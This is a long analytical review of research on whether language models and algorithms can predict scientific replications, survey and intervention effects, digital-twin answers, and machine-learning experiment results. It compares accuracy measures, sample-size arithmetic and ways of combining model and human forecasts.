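Nobody seems to have published a study that compared a language model with a prediction market, or with an expert survey, on replications whose results were still unknown. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but its artificial traders are simple algorithms, not language models. The team trained them on the outcomes of 402 earlier replications. A program reduces each paper to 41 features, such as its statistics, authors and journal. Each algorithm represents one earlier paper and always bets the same way, either that a finding will replicate or that it won't. It places its bet when a new paper's features are close enough to those of its own paper.

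The team ran its markets in April 2023, before the outcomes were public. For 15 findings in economics, sociology and psychology, it ran three separate markets, one with algorithms only, one with people only and one with both. The final prices give these scores:

| Market | Correct predictions out of 15 | Average absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only | 8 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
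| People and algorithms together | 7 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| People only | 9 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so none of the markets was clearly better than a forecast made with no information. The algorithms priced all 15 findings between 0.62 and 0.71, in effect predicting that all of them would replicate, and eight did. On these 15 findings the people-only markets did slightly better on all three measures, although Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets consistently matched or beat the others. With so few outcomes, the order could easily be different in another test.

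Earlier machine methods have a mixed record. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained statistical models on four replication projects and got 70% of outcomes right, about as accurate as prediction markets among scientists. They then registered predictions for a new project and got 71% right. The three automated systems in the SCORE programme, which also ran the human forecasts of 3,000 papers, failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't, according to *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*. The developers had designed them to predict human experts' judgements, so the systems might have done better with more replication outcomes to learn from. The Center for Open Science reports that the programme's two human methods reached 76% and 78% on their best measures.

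The Center for Open Science says teams in its public contest could use language models or any other automated method. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, which summarises both rounds, reports that the median team's accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second. The median team's AUC, the chance of scoring a replicated claim above a failed one, rose from 0.53 to 0.66. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports an AUC of 0.76 for each human method in SCORE.

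People scored 0.10 higher in AUC than the median team, but this is weak evidence that they forecast better. The human figure is based on 37 outcomes. If about half of those findings replicated, its standard error is about 0.08, and the gap is little more than one standard error of the difference. The two figures also come from different sets of claims. AUC is a reasonable measure to compare across sets because, unlike a Brier score, it doesn't depend directly on how many claims replicate. But replication is easier to predict in some sets than in others, for instance if more of the claims have very strong or very weak p-values.

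*Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the best automated entries did as well as or better than earlier attempts to predict these claims, depending on the comparison. However, the top score on a leaderboard is a poor estimate of how well a method will do next time, because an entry picked as the best after the results are known is likely to have been helped by luck. Suppose 15 teams each submit three sets of predictions, and all 45 have a true AUC of 0.66. With 130 claims, the standard error is about 0.05, so the best of the 45 would score about 0.76 if their errors were independent. Every team predicts the same claims, so the errors are correlated and the real advantage from luck is smaller.

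An indirect comparison can reveal only large differences. This one suggests that automated methods, which did little better than chance in the first round, are now clearly better than guessing, but it doesn't show whether people predict better. Matching the markets is also a low bar, since Vu and Faridani's formula does it. The Center for Open Science has set a more useful target, a Brier score consistently below 0.20, which the markets on past replications did not reach either.

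A direct comparison between a model and a prediction market would need many replications. When two forecasters give probabilities near 50% that differ by about 20 percentage points, their squared errors on one finding differ by about 0.2, in either direction. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 in their Brier scores would then require nearly 800 findings. The 103 findings in the four pooled market projects would be enough only to detect a difference of about 0.055. Those outcomes are also public, so a fair comparison would need new replications. The organisers would have to record the model's probabilities when the market opens and hide the market prices from the model, since it could otherwise repeat them.

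### Averaging people and models

Researchers can combine forecasts from people and models. In the 2024 preprint, Hewitt and colleagues averaged the human forecasts with GPT-4's and got a correlation of 0.88 with the measured effects, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4 alone and 0.79 for people alone.

Averaging helps when two forecasters make different mistakes. If GPT-4 overestimates one message's effect by 4 points and people underestimate it by 2, the average is only 1 point too high. If both overestimate it, by 3 and 5 points, the average is 4 points too high and nothing cancels. The gain therefore depends on how often the errors go in the same direction. If both sets of forecasts have the same spread, then

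correlation of the average = (a + b) / √(2 × (1 + c))

where a and b are the two forecasters' correlations with the results, and c is the correlation between their forecasts. Putting in 0.85, 0.79 and 0.88 gives a c of about 0.74. Two forecasters with completely unrelated errors would still agree to some extent, because both partly track the truth. Here that agreement alone would give a correlation of 0.85 × 0.79, or 0.67. The remaining agreement implies that GPT-4's errors and people's errors had a correlation of only about 0.2.

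| Correlation between the two sets of errors | Correlation of the average with the results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.82 |

In this case, the average beats GPT-4 alone as long as the errors have a correlation below about 0.6. Giving GPT-4 more weight would have made almost no difference, since even the best weights would give a correlation of 0.88 with the results. Averaging gives a modest but useful improvement, cutting the share of variation left unexplained from about 28% to 23%. The averaged forecasts would still need shrinking.

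BrainBench also suggests that people and models make different mistakes. Luo and colleagues found that the difficulty of items correlated at only 0.15 between models and experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Adding a second model to the first would therefore probably help less than adding a group of people, even if the second model is more accurate than the people. These figures measure item difficulty, not errors in predicted effect sizes, so they support the point only indirectly.

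Combining forecasts helps only if both are informative, though. One psychology finding in Chakravorti and colleagues' markets failed to replicate. The people-only market had priced it at 0.17 and the algorithms at 0.71, and the mixed market closed at 0.57, wrongly favoring replication. In the mixed market, each algorithm had $500 to spend and each person had $25. Averaging might add little in the megastudies, too. If GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.37 with the results, the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.25, and their errors again had a correlation of 0.2, the average forecast would have a correlation of about 0.39 with the results.

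Researchers also have to decide whether to show people the model's forecast before they make their own. Chakravorti and colleagues cite work by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd less accurate, because people who take the same advice start making the same mistakes. This effect was small in Auckland. After people used the chatbot, the variance of their forecasts fell only from 0.29 to 0.27, while the error of their average forecast fell from 0.13 to 0.08. But GPT-4's own average forecast had an error of 0.03, so people gained only part of the model's accuracy by using the chatbot. Collecting people's forecasts first and averaging them with the model's afterwards keeps the errors as independent as possible and lets the researcher choose how much weight to give each.

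## Where model forecasts of human behaviour go wrong

Averaging forecasts from people and models cancels errors that differ between them, but some errors recur in almost every model. Several teams have built tests to find these recurring errors. Nearly all the tests use simulated participants, so their results apply less clearly to forecasts that models make directly from study plans.

### Realistic answers, wrong effects

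The weak link Li found between realistic answers and accurate effects comes mainly from an experiment on climate attitudes. Each participant received one of 11 interventions, such as reading a message about scientific consensus or writing to future generations, or no intervention. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100. They could also work to have up to eight trees planted, and Li rescaled the number of trees to the same range. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated each person from a profile that included age, education, possessions and political views.

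Li measured two kinds of error on the same simulated answers. The individual error is the gap between a person's real and simulated answers. The effect error is the gap between the measured and simulated effects of an intervention in one country. For comparison, Li fitted two ordinary regressions to human answers.

| Forecaster | Individual error (points) | Effect error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
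| Three models, profile only | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Three models, with answers from six similar people | 22.8–25.0 | higher in 8 of 9 cases |
| Three models, reasoning from values to behaviour | mixed changes | 5.4–5.8 |

The models predicted individuals' answers nearly as accurately as the regressions did, but their errors on treatment effects were twice as large. This is possible because most of the individual error comes from differences between people that a profile doesn't explain. Suppose answers in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points. A forecaster who predicts the correct group average for everyone misses individuals by 23.9 points on average. If the forecaster instead puts the treated group's average 9 points too high, the average miss for treated individuals rises only to 25.0 points, but the predicted treatment effect is wrong by 9 points.

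A model can also predict individual yes-or-no outcomes well and still miss an effect entirely. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, an effect of 5 percentage points changes the Brier score for individual predictions by only about 0.002.

Some of the effect error in Li's table comes from noise in the measured effects. With 62 countries and 12 groups, each group averages only 80 people per country. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, chance puts the measured effect about 4 points from the truth on average. Most of the regressions' error may therefore be noise, and the models' true disadvantage is probably more than twofold.

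Li also chose the prompts that best reproduced known answers, as a careful researcher might before a new experiment. Those answers came from 5,093 people in the control group, so this method couldn't select for accuracy about effects. The most realistic prompt, which added the real answers of six similar people, raised the effect error for tree planting from 8.4 to 44.2 points for Claude and from 16.4 to 36.7 for Gemini. This is surprising because the six people had received the same intervention in the same country, so the prompts for treated people contained real evidence about its effect. The prompt that told the model to reason from a person's values to their behaviour lowered the effect error in eight of nine cases, but its errors on individual answers did not consistently set it apart from the other prompts.

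The forecasts go wrong partly because the models link attitudes too closely to behaviour. Belief in climate change correlated with tree planting at only 0.11 among real participants, but at 0.39 in GPT simulations based on the profile alone and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. If a model predicts that people act on their beliefs, it will also predict that a persuasive message changes what they do. GPT-4's weaker results in field megastudies may have a similar cause. But the reasoning prompt produced both the most exaggerated link and the smallest errors in predicted effects, so the link can't explain all of the failure.

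Li then edited the text of three interventions, reversing the argument in one version. The predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the right direction, while those on tree planting followed no consistent pattern. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* also found that models and people react differently when a small rewording changes the meaning of a text.

Li found a similar mismatch in two further experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries. All three experiments concern climate change, and the models were small and are now old, so the gap may be a different size in current models, but the arithmetic of individual error applies to any model. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues more generally that matching people on past tasks cannot guarantee valid answers on a new one.

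### Differences between groups

Researchers often want to know who responds most to an intervention. In a 2024 preprint, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict how treatment effects differ by gender, ethnicity or party. The raw correlations between predicted and measured differences were near zero, but they were higher after an adjustment for sampling noise.

The adjustment matters because estimates of interactions are very noisy. Suppose the effect in a whole sample has a standard error of 0.05 SD. The effect in each half of the sample then has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between the halves has one of 0.10. If the true differences between groups have a standard deviation of 0.03, only 8% of the variance in the measured differences is real. Even perfect forecasts would then have an expected correlation of 0.29 with the measured differences, and the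 adjustment would raise a raw correlation of 0.10 to 0.35. If the researcher instead estimated the true standard deviation at 0.02, the adjusted correlation would be 0.51. A raw correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that the model can't predict group differences, and a much higher adjusted one is weak evidence that it can.

GPT-4 was about as accurate for one group as for another, but a forecaster who ignores groups can get the same result. Suppose five messages raise support among Democrats by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and among Republicans by 1.2, 1.8, 3.1, 4.2 and 4.7. Someone who forecasts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for both parties gets a correlation of 1 for Democrats and 0.99 for Republicans. These forecasts score well because the parties barely differ, even though they contain no information about how the parties differ.

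A better test would use messages that move the parties by clearly different amounts, or in opposite directions. It would also need large samples, because detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

Across countries, too, low errors in predicting individuals were a poor guide to low errors in predicting effects. Li's alternative prompts reduced individual errors most in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in places with wider internet access, but none of the country characteristics that Li examined was associated with larger reductions in effect errors. In the GPT simulations, only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the ten countries with the lowest individual errors and the ten with the lowest effect errors. Two random lists of ten from the 62 countries would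 typically share one or two.

### Copying individual people

A digital twin is a simulated participant that copies one real person, usually from a long record of that person's answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins of 1,784 Americans on 19 new pre-registered studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The participants had earlier spent an average of 145 minutes answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. GPT-4.1 read each person's answers and then took the new studies as that person.

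| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy for individuals | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Adding the long questionnaire to the demographic facts barely improved the model's accuracy, but it did help the model rank people. Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4, twins who answer 3 and 3 are each off by one point, and so are twins who answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair are in the right order.

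An earlier project, which made twins from two-hour interviews, reported a much higher correlation. Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated the correlation across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which policies most people like or dislike. They calculated it across people for each question, so the model had to predict how people's answers to the same question differ.

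The task is also hard for other methods. Peng and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning method on real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with answers from 650 people. The twins, which were given no answers to the new questions, had about the same correlation as the version trained on 180 people. On accuracy, they only matched a version trained on about 75 people.

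The first of five distortions that Peng and colleagues describe is that the twins vary too little. Their standard deviation was smaller than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.175 from the answer the model gave with no information about the person, but 0.252 from the real person's answer.

The second distortion is stereotyping. The twins were closer still, at 0.132, to versions based on demographic facts alone. Similarly, in the vaccination trials in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, three of four open models without special training predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income, education and employment, but the human data showed almost no such pattern.

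Third, the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Fourth, their answers were biased. Compared with their human counterparts, the twins expressed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and they rated online targeting as less intrusive.

A slant that is the same in every condition cancels out of a treatment effect, but the fifth distortion, excessive rationality, does not, because many experiments measure a mistake people make. The twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions, and they failed to show the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding an option changes how people choose between the others. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one.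 Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the famous result from its training data.

Human experts predicted people's behaviour better than they predicted the twins'. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly academics and managers, to forecast the average outcomes for people and for twins in five of the experiments. The treatment effect in people fell within the 95% interval of the experts' forecasts in all five experiments, but the effect in twins fell within it in only two. Researchers therefore can't rely on intuition to tell when a twin's results will differ from a person's.

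*AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), a *Science News* article, reports that AI twins don't yet reproduce the views of the people they copy. The correlations in Peng and colleagues' study support this, and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. But twins that copy individuals poorly could still estimate an average effect well, so the study is weaker evidence about forecasting experiments than the headline suggests.

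### Effects where people showed none

*Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) compares simulated results with published ones from 154 experiments in which people read a short scenario and report how they would react. The experiments come from 50 articles randomly selected from five psychology and management journals. GPT-4 took the place of the participants, with samples 1.5 times the original size. The final version, published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025, covers 156 experiments and three models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3). The table gives the 2024 figures for GPT-4.

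| Result with people | Result with GPT-4 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant main effect | Significant, same direction | 76% (317 of 417) |
| Significant interaction | Significant, same direction | 47% (39 of 83) |
| No significant main effect | Significant | 72% |
| No significant interaction | Significant | 57% |

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* reports that the three models in the final version of the study reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, which are the effects of changing one part of a scenario. The models also produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

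A significant result from GPT-4 is weak evidence that people produced one too. People produced significant results for 77% of the main effects, and GPT-4 did for 86%. If all the published rates describe the same set of effects, a significant result from GPT-4 raises the chance that the human result was significant only from 77% to 81%. A non-significant result is more informative, because it lowers that chance to about 51%.

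These false alarms occur partly because simulated answers vary less than human ones. Suppose 100 people in each group rate a scenario on a seven-point scale, their answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the groups' averages differ by 0.2 points. The standard error of the difference is 0.21, so the difference isn't significant. A simulation might find the same difference with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 150 answers per group, which gives a standard error of 0.06 and a highly significant result. In Cui and colleagues' preprint, GPT-4's confidence intervals were narrower than the human ones for 97% of main effects. Researchers can also make a simulated standard error as small as they like by collecting more answers from the model, without learning anything more about people.

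The simulated effects were also too large. Expressed as correlations, they averaged 0.32, compared with 0.24 in the original studies, and only 19% of GPT-4's 95% confidence intervals contained the original effect. The original effects were probably too large themselves. If they were inflated as much as those in the papers the Center for Open Science replicated, GPT-4's effects would be about three times as large as the effects found by repeating the studies with people.

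The 76% success rate looks less impressive for the same reason. Only about half of published social-science findings replicate with new human participants, so a simulation that reproduces three quarters of them may be reproducing some findings that aren't real. Cui and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead be more sensitive to weak effects that human studies miss. That could explain some of the cases where people showed no effect, but probably not most.

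GPT-4 did worse on socially sensitive topics. The preprint's regression estimates put its chance of reproducing an effect at about 43% if the study involved race or ethnicity and about 63% if it involved ethics, for an effect that would otherwise have a 76% chance. Tsinghua University also mentions gender, but the preprint found no clear drop there. Li Ning, who led the project, blames the safeguards that developers build into the models, which tended to give the ethically safe answer even when the models were told to ignore social norms. A simulated study of prejudice may therefore find much less prejudice than a real one would.

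### Using predictions beside a human sample

Many methodologists respond to these failures by keeping some human participants and using model predictions to supplement the data from them. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using the models in economics, recommends collecting at least some human responses and adding simulated participants to the real ones rather than replacing them. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* develops this approach for randomised trials in which researchers observe outcomes for some people and have predictions for everyone.

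The basic method, which Zhu and colleagues applied to simulated groups, subtracts the model's average error in the human sample from its average prediction in the large pool. Suppose a model predicts that a message will raise support by 8 points in a pool of 10,000 people, and researchers test the message on 500 of them. For those 500, the model predicts a rise of 7 points, but the real rise is 3. The average error is therefore 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 8 − 4 = 4 points.

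The model doesn't have to be accurate for the correction to work. If its predictions were all 20 points higher, at +28 and +27, the error would be +24 and the corrected estimate would still be +4.

The people tested to correct a model's forecast have to be a random sample of the pool. Suppose they were all Democrats, and the model exaggerated the effect by 4 points for Democrats and by 10 for Republicans. After subtracting 4 points, the forecast for Republicans would still be 6 points too high.

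### When the correction saves participants

A correction is only as precise as the measurement of the error, which comes from the human sample. So the method saves participants when the model's errors vary less from person to person than people's answers do. With a simple average and the best weight on the predictions, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from

n / (1 − r² × N / (N + n))

people without a model. Here n is the number of people tested, N is the number of other people with predictions only, and r is the correlation between predictions and real answers. The table shows the gain as a percentage of n.

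| Correlation of predictions with answers | Gain if N is three times n | Gain if N is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 178% |

With a correlation of 0.20, the digital twins would therefore improve the estimate by at most as much as adding 4% more participants. If predictions vary as much as real answers and are given full weight, they make the estimate worse unless the correlation is above 0.5.

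Models can help predict which individuals will act even when they get the average effect of a treatment wrong. In the Swedish vaccination trial in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, models trained on a pilot estimated that a payment would raise vaccination by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, but the effect was 4.7 points among the people held out for testing. The same models still improved precision by up to 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 people to a sample of 1,657, because four survey questions on attitudes to vaccines helped to predict who would get vaccinated. An ordinary regression on those four questions came within 3 percentage points of the best model's gain.

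The saving also depended on a pilot with about as many people as the sample of 1,657. The researchers used the pilot data only for training, though adding those people to the sample would have roughly doubled it. In Ghana the models brought no real gain, because whole villages tended to accept or refuse vaccination together and people's profiles weren't enough to predict which villages would accept.

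The value of a language model's predictions varies a lot from one outcome to another. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measured how many real observations a standard machine-learning method needs to predict as well as a language model. In a long-running American household survey, the method needed about 20 observations for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership. A researcher with data on 100 people would therefore predict wages better by training on that data, and home ownership better by using the language model.

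Larger gains are possible. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) used data from a trial that paid 1,000 adults $1,000 a month for three years. When outcomes were available for only 10% of participants, adding a model's predictions cut the variance of 14 estimated effects by 8.5% to 42.7%, equivalent to having outcomes for 9% to 75% more people. The comparison was with estimates that used those outcomes alone, and a regression on participants' earlier incomes might have achieved part of the gain.

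Once researchers have outcomes for everyone, they can add a model's prediction of each person's outcome to a regression, as they would age or income. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) recommends this because bad predictions don't bias the estimated treatment effect or make it less precise. The model must not see anyone's group or outcome. In a test on a technology platform, the predictions added little to what each user's earlier behaviour already showed. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) reports gains over a standard adjustment, but these came from simulations based on a real trial.

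In a short survey, most of the cost is in finding people and recording their profiles, so predicting their answers instead of asking for them saves very little. Savings are more likely where the outcome is expensive to measure, as when researchers verify vaccinations or follow incomes for years.

The correction needs results from the experiment itself, so it can't be used to forecast a study before it starts. The closest substitute is a correction from earlier experiments, such as the 0.56 rescaling of GPT-4's predicted effects. Li recommends calibrating against similar experiments where they exist, or running a small study with real people. If neither is possible, a researcher can edit the intervention and check that the predicted effect changes sensibly. The tree-planting predictions failed that check, but passing it wouldn't have proved them accurate.

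## Predicting the results of machine-learning experiments

A machine-learning experiment changes a model, its training or its code and then measures a score. Language models can already propose such changes, write the code and run it, but they can propose far more changes than anyone can test. An agent that could predict which ideas will work would avoid most of that testing. Predicting these experiments is closer to AI research than predicting survey results, because the experiments are about machine learning and the forecaster often proposed them. Most tests of this ability so far, though, use small experiments that a program can score within minutes or hours.

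### Which of two ideas works better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a simple kind of forecast. The forecaster reads summaries of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and predicts which one wins on more benchmarks. The team collected methods and results from conference papers, using 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one method published after June 1, 2024, the training cutoff of GPT-4.1.

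With summaries of related papers but no extra training, GPT-4.1 got 51.9% of the pairs right. After training on the 6,000 older pairs, it got 77%. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted a changed answer as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. The untrained models may therefore have had some skill that their unstable answers hid, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing.

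Authors usually publish a new method when it beats older ones, so a forecaster could score well by always picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the trained system was about as accurate when the older idea had won.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing also judged 45 of the pairs, with five people on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact would have given 60%. Each score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the system's lead is suggestive at most.

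A cleaner test used 35 unpublished projects on new ways of prompting language models. An AI agent proposed half the ideas and human experts the other half, and researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Excluding ties left 33 pairs, each comparing a new idea with its baseline. The system predicted 21 correctly (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. It would have been useful to compare the system with a forecaster that always picked the baseline, on the assumption that most new ideas fail.

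### Forecasting the size of a change

Picking the better of two ideas doesn't require estimating how much better it is. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models for a numerical prediction. They used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The tasks included identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares in New York. For each task, they started from a working program that would place near the middle of the competition's leaderboard.

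GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 each proposed and implemented four changes to that program, then proposed two further changes to each of the four modified programs. That makes 12 ideas per model on each task, or 288 in all, of which the team could analyse 269. In half of the prompts, the team asked for changes that would improve the score, and in the other half for changes that a competent researcher might propose in good faith but that would make the score worse.

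Five models then forecast the new score, given the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact lines of code that would change. To put the tasks on one scale, Bansal and colleagues divided every real and predicted change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the real changes on that task. Their main measure is R², the square of the correlation between forecasts and results, so an R² of 0.49 means a correlation of 0.70.

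| Forecaster | R² | Direction right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

The direction scores are less impressive than they look because the proposer's aim is already a good predictor of the direction. Of the ideas meant to improve the score, 88% of Fable's, 62% of Astra's and 52% of Kimi's raised it. Of those meant to lower it, 15% of Fable's and Astra's and 27% of Kimi's raised it. Someone who knew only each proposer's aim would have predicted up to about 74% of the directions correctly. Opus 5.5 did better without being told the aim, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did worse.

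Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on identifying leaves. With only about 34 ideas per task, a few that change the score a lot can determine these figures. In one competition, the task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, and Fable proposed adding a column for whether the giver's username was known. This raised the score by 2.75σ, probably because a giver is known only if somebody gave the pizza. Opus 5.5 forecast a rise of 2.96σ, but Kimi K3 forecast a fall. On dog breeds, Opus 5.5 expected a much stronger penalty on large weights in the starting classifier to worsen the score by 1.29σ, but it improved the score by 1.00σ.

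Models didn't favour their own ideas. After adjusting for each model's general optimism, a model's forecasts for its own proposals were only 0.01σ higher than other forecasters' forecasts for the same ideas (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). Who implemented an idea also mattered little. In a separate set of 66 ideas that both Fable and Kimi implemented, the two results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 ideas. More reasoning helped the strongest models, and raised the R² of Opus 5.5 from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest.

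Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so training noise makes the models look worse at prediction than they are. Asking for bad ideas as well as good ones has the opposite effect, because it spreads out the outcomes, making them easier to tell apart.

### Picking one idea out of ten

A researcher with more ideas than computing time mostly needs the forecasts to put the best ones first. If forecasts and results both follow bell curves, Bansal and colleagues' selection rule is

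expected gain of the top-ranked idea = √R² × expected gain of the best idea

where both gains are measured from the average idea. The rule holds because √R² is the correlation. An idea whose forecast is one standard deviation above average has a result that is, on average, √R² standard deviations above average. For Opus 5.5, √R² is 0.70, so its top-ranked idea gives about 70% of the best idea's gain. For Kimi K3 the figure is 36%.

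Suppose a researcher has ten ideas for improving a model's accuracy, and their effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so testing all ten and keeping the best has an expected gain of about 3.1 points. The table shows the expected gain, in points, from testing fewer.

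| How the researcher chooses | Run one idea | Run three and keep the best |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 1.7 |
| By Kimi K3's forecasts | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| By Opus 5.5's forecasts | 2.2 | 2.9 |

With the better forecaster, three runs give about 93% of the gain available from ten. Even the weak forecaster is much better than none. But these gains are relative to the average idea, which may do harm. If the average idea lowered performance by 1 point, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranked first would raise it by only about 1.2 points, and Kimi's first choice would raise it by almost nothing.

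The 70% is also probably too high for ordinary research, where every candidate is meant to be an improvement. If leaving out the deliberately bad ideas halved the variation that Opus 5.5 can predict and left the rest unchanged, its R² would fall from 0.49 to about 0.32, and its first choice would give 57% of the best idea's gain.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose which candidates a research agent would run. The agent's average score on a research benchmark rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing.

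### Longer projects and human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark of eight research projects on problems like choosing data for training a language model. Each project is a sequence of experiments, and each result bears on what to try next. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always implements the experiments. Each project is limited to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work.

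For a separate test of prediction, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 of these runs, on four of the projects. Each forecaster read the project description, the experiment to predict, and the earlier experiments in that run with their scores, then predicted the new score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If that average was 0.10, an error of 0.05 would count as 0.5.

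| Forecast | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Same score as the last experiment | 0.608 |
| Best score so far | 0.561 |
| Noise floor | 0.211 |

To estimate the noise floor, the researchers reran 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds and calculated the error that a forecaster would still make if they knew each experiment's true average. The real floor is probably higher, since the coding agent can also implement the same description in different ways. By their estimate, models have closed about half of the gap between the last-score forecast and the floor, which implies an error of about 0.41. Measured from the best score so far, which is a harder baseline to beat, models have closed about 43% of the gap. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the fitted trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

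Nobody asked people to make these predictions, but 24 human experts worked on the same projects with the same budget and coding agent. At least two experts worked on each project, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the baseline. Their compute multiplier compares the computing time that two researchers need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time as the experts. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

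The experts were still better at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. The projects give fast and reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four projects, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few projects the drop could be due to chance.

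The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while prediction error has fallen much more slowly. Models therefore seem to be getting better at choosing experiments for reasons besides more accurate score forecasts, such as better ideas or better use of results. Forecasting may still help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 write at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments) before it could sit idle during an experiment, it often recorded numerical predictions in advance. It was 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no gain.

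### Forecasting their own proposals

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether language models predict an experiment's result better when they have read the literature and designed the experiment than when they read only the plan. Six models each received seven recent papers on natural language processing and their code. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. It set a numerical threshold for each experiment and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of the proposer's opinion of them.

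Kanke also gave the paper and the five plans to a fresh copy of the same model, which could not search the literature or see the proposer's reasoning.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Share of thresholds passed on the other six papers | 0.240 |
| The model that proposed the experiment | 0.192 |
| Average of all six models reading only the paper and the plans | 0.179 |

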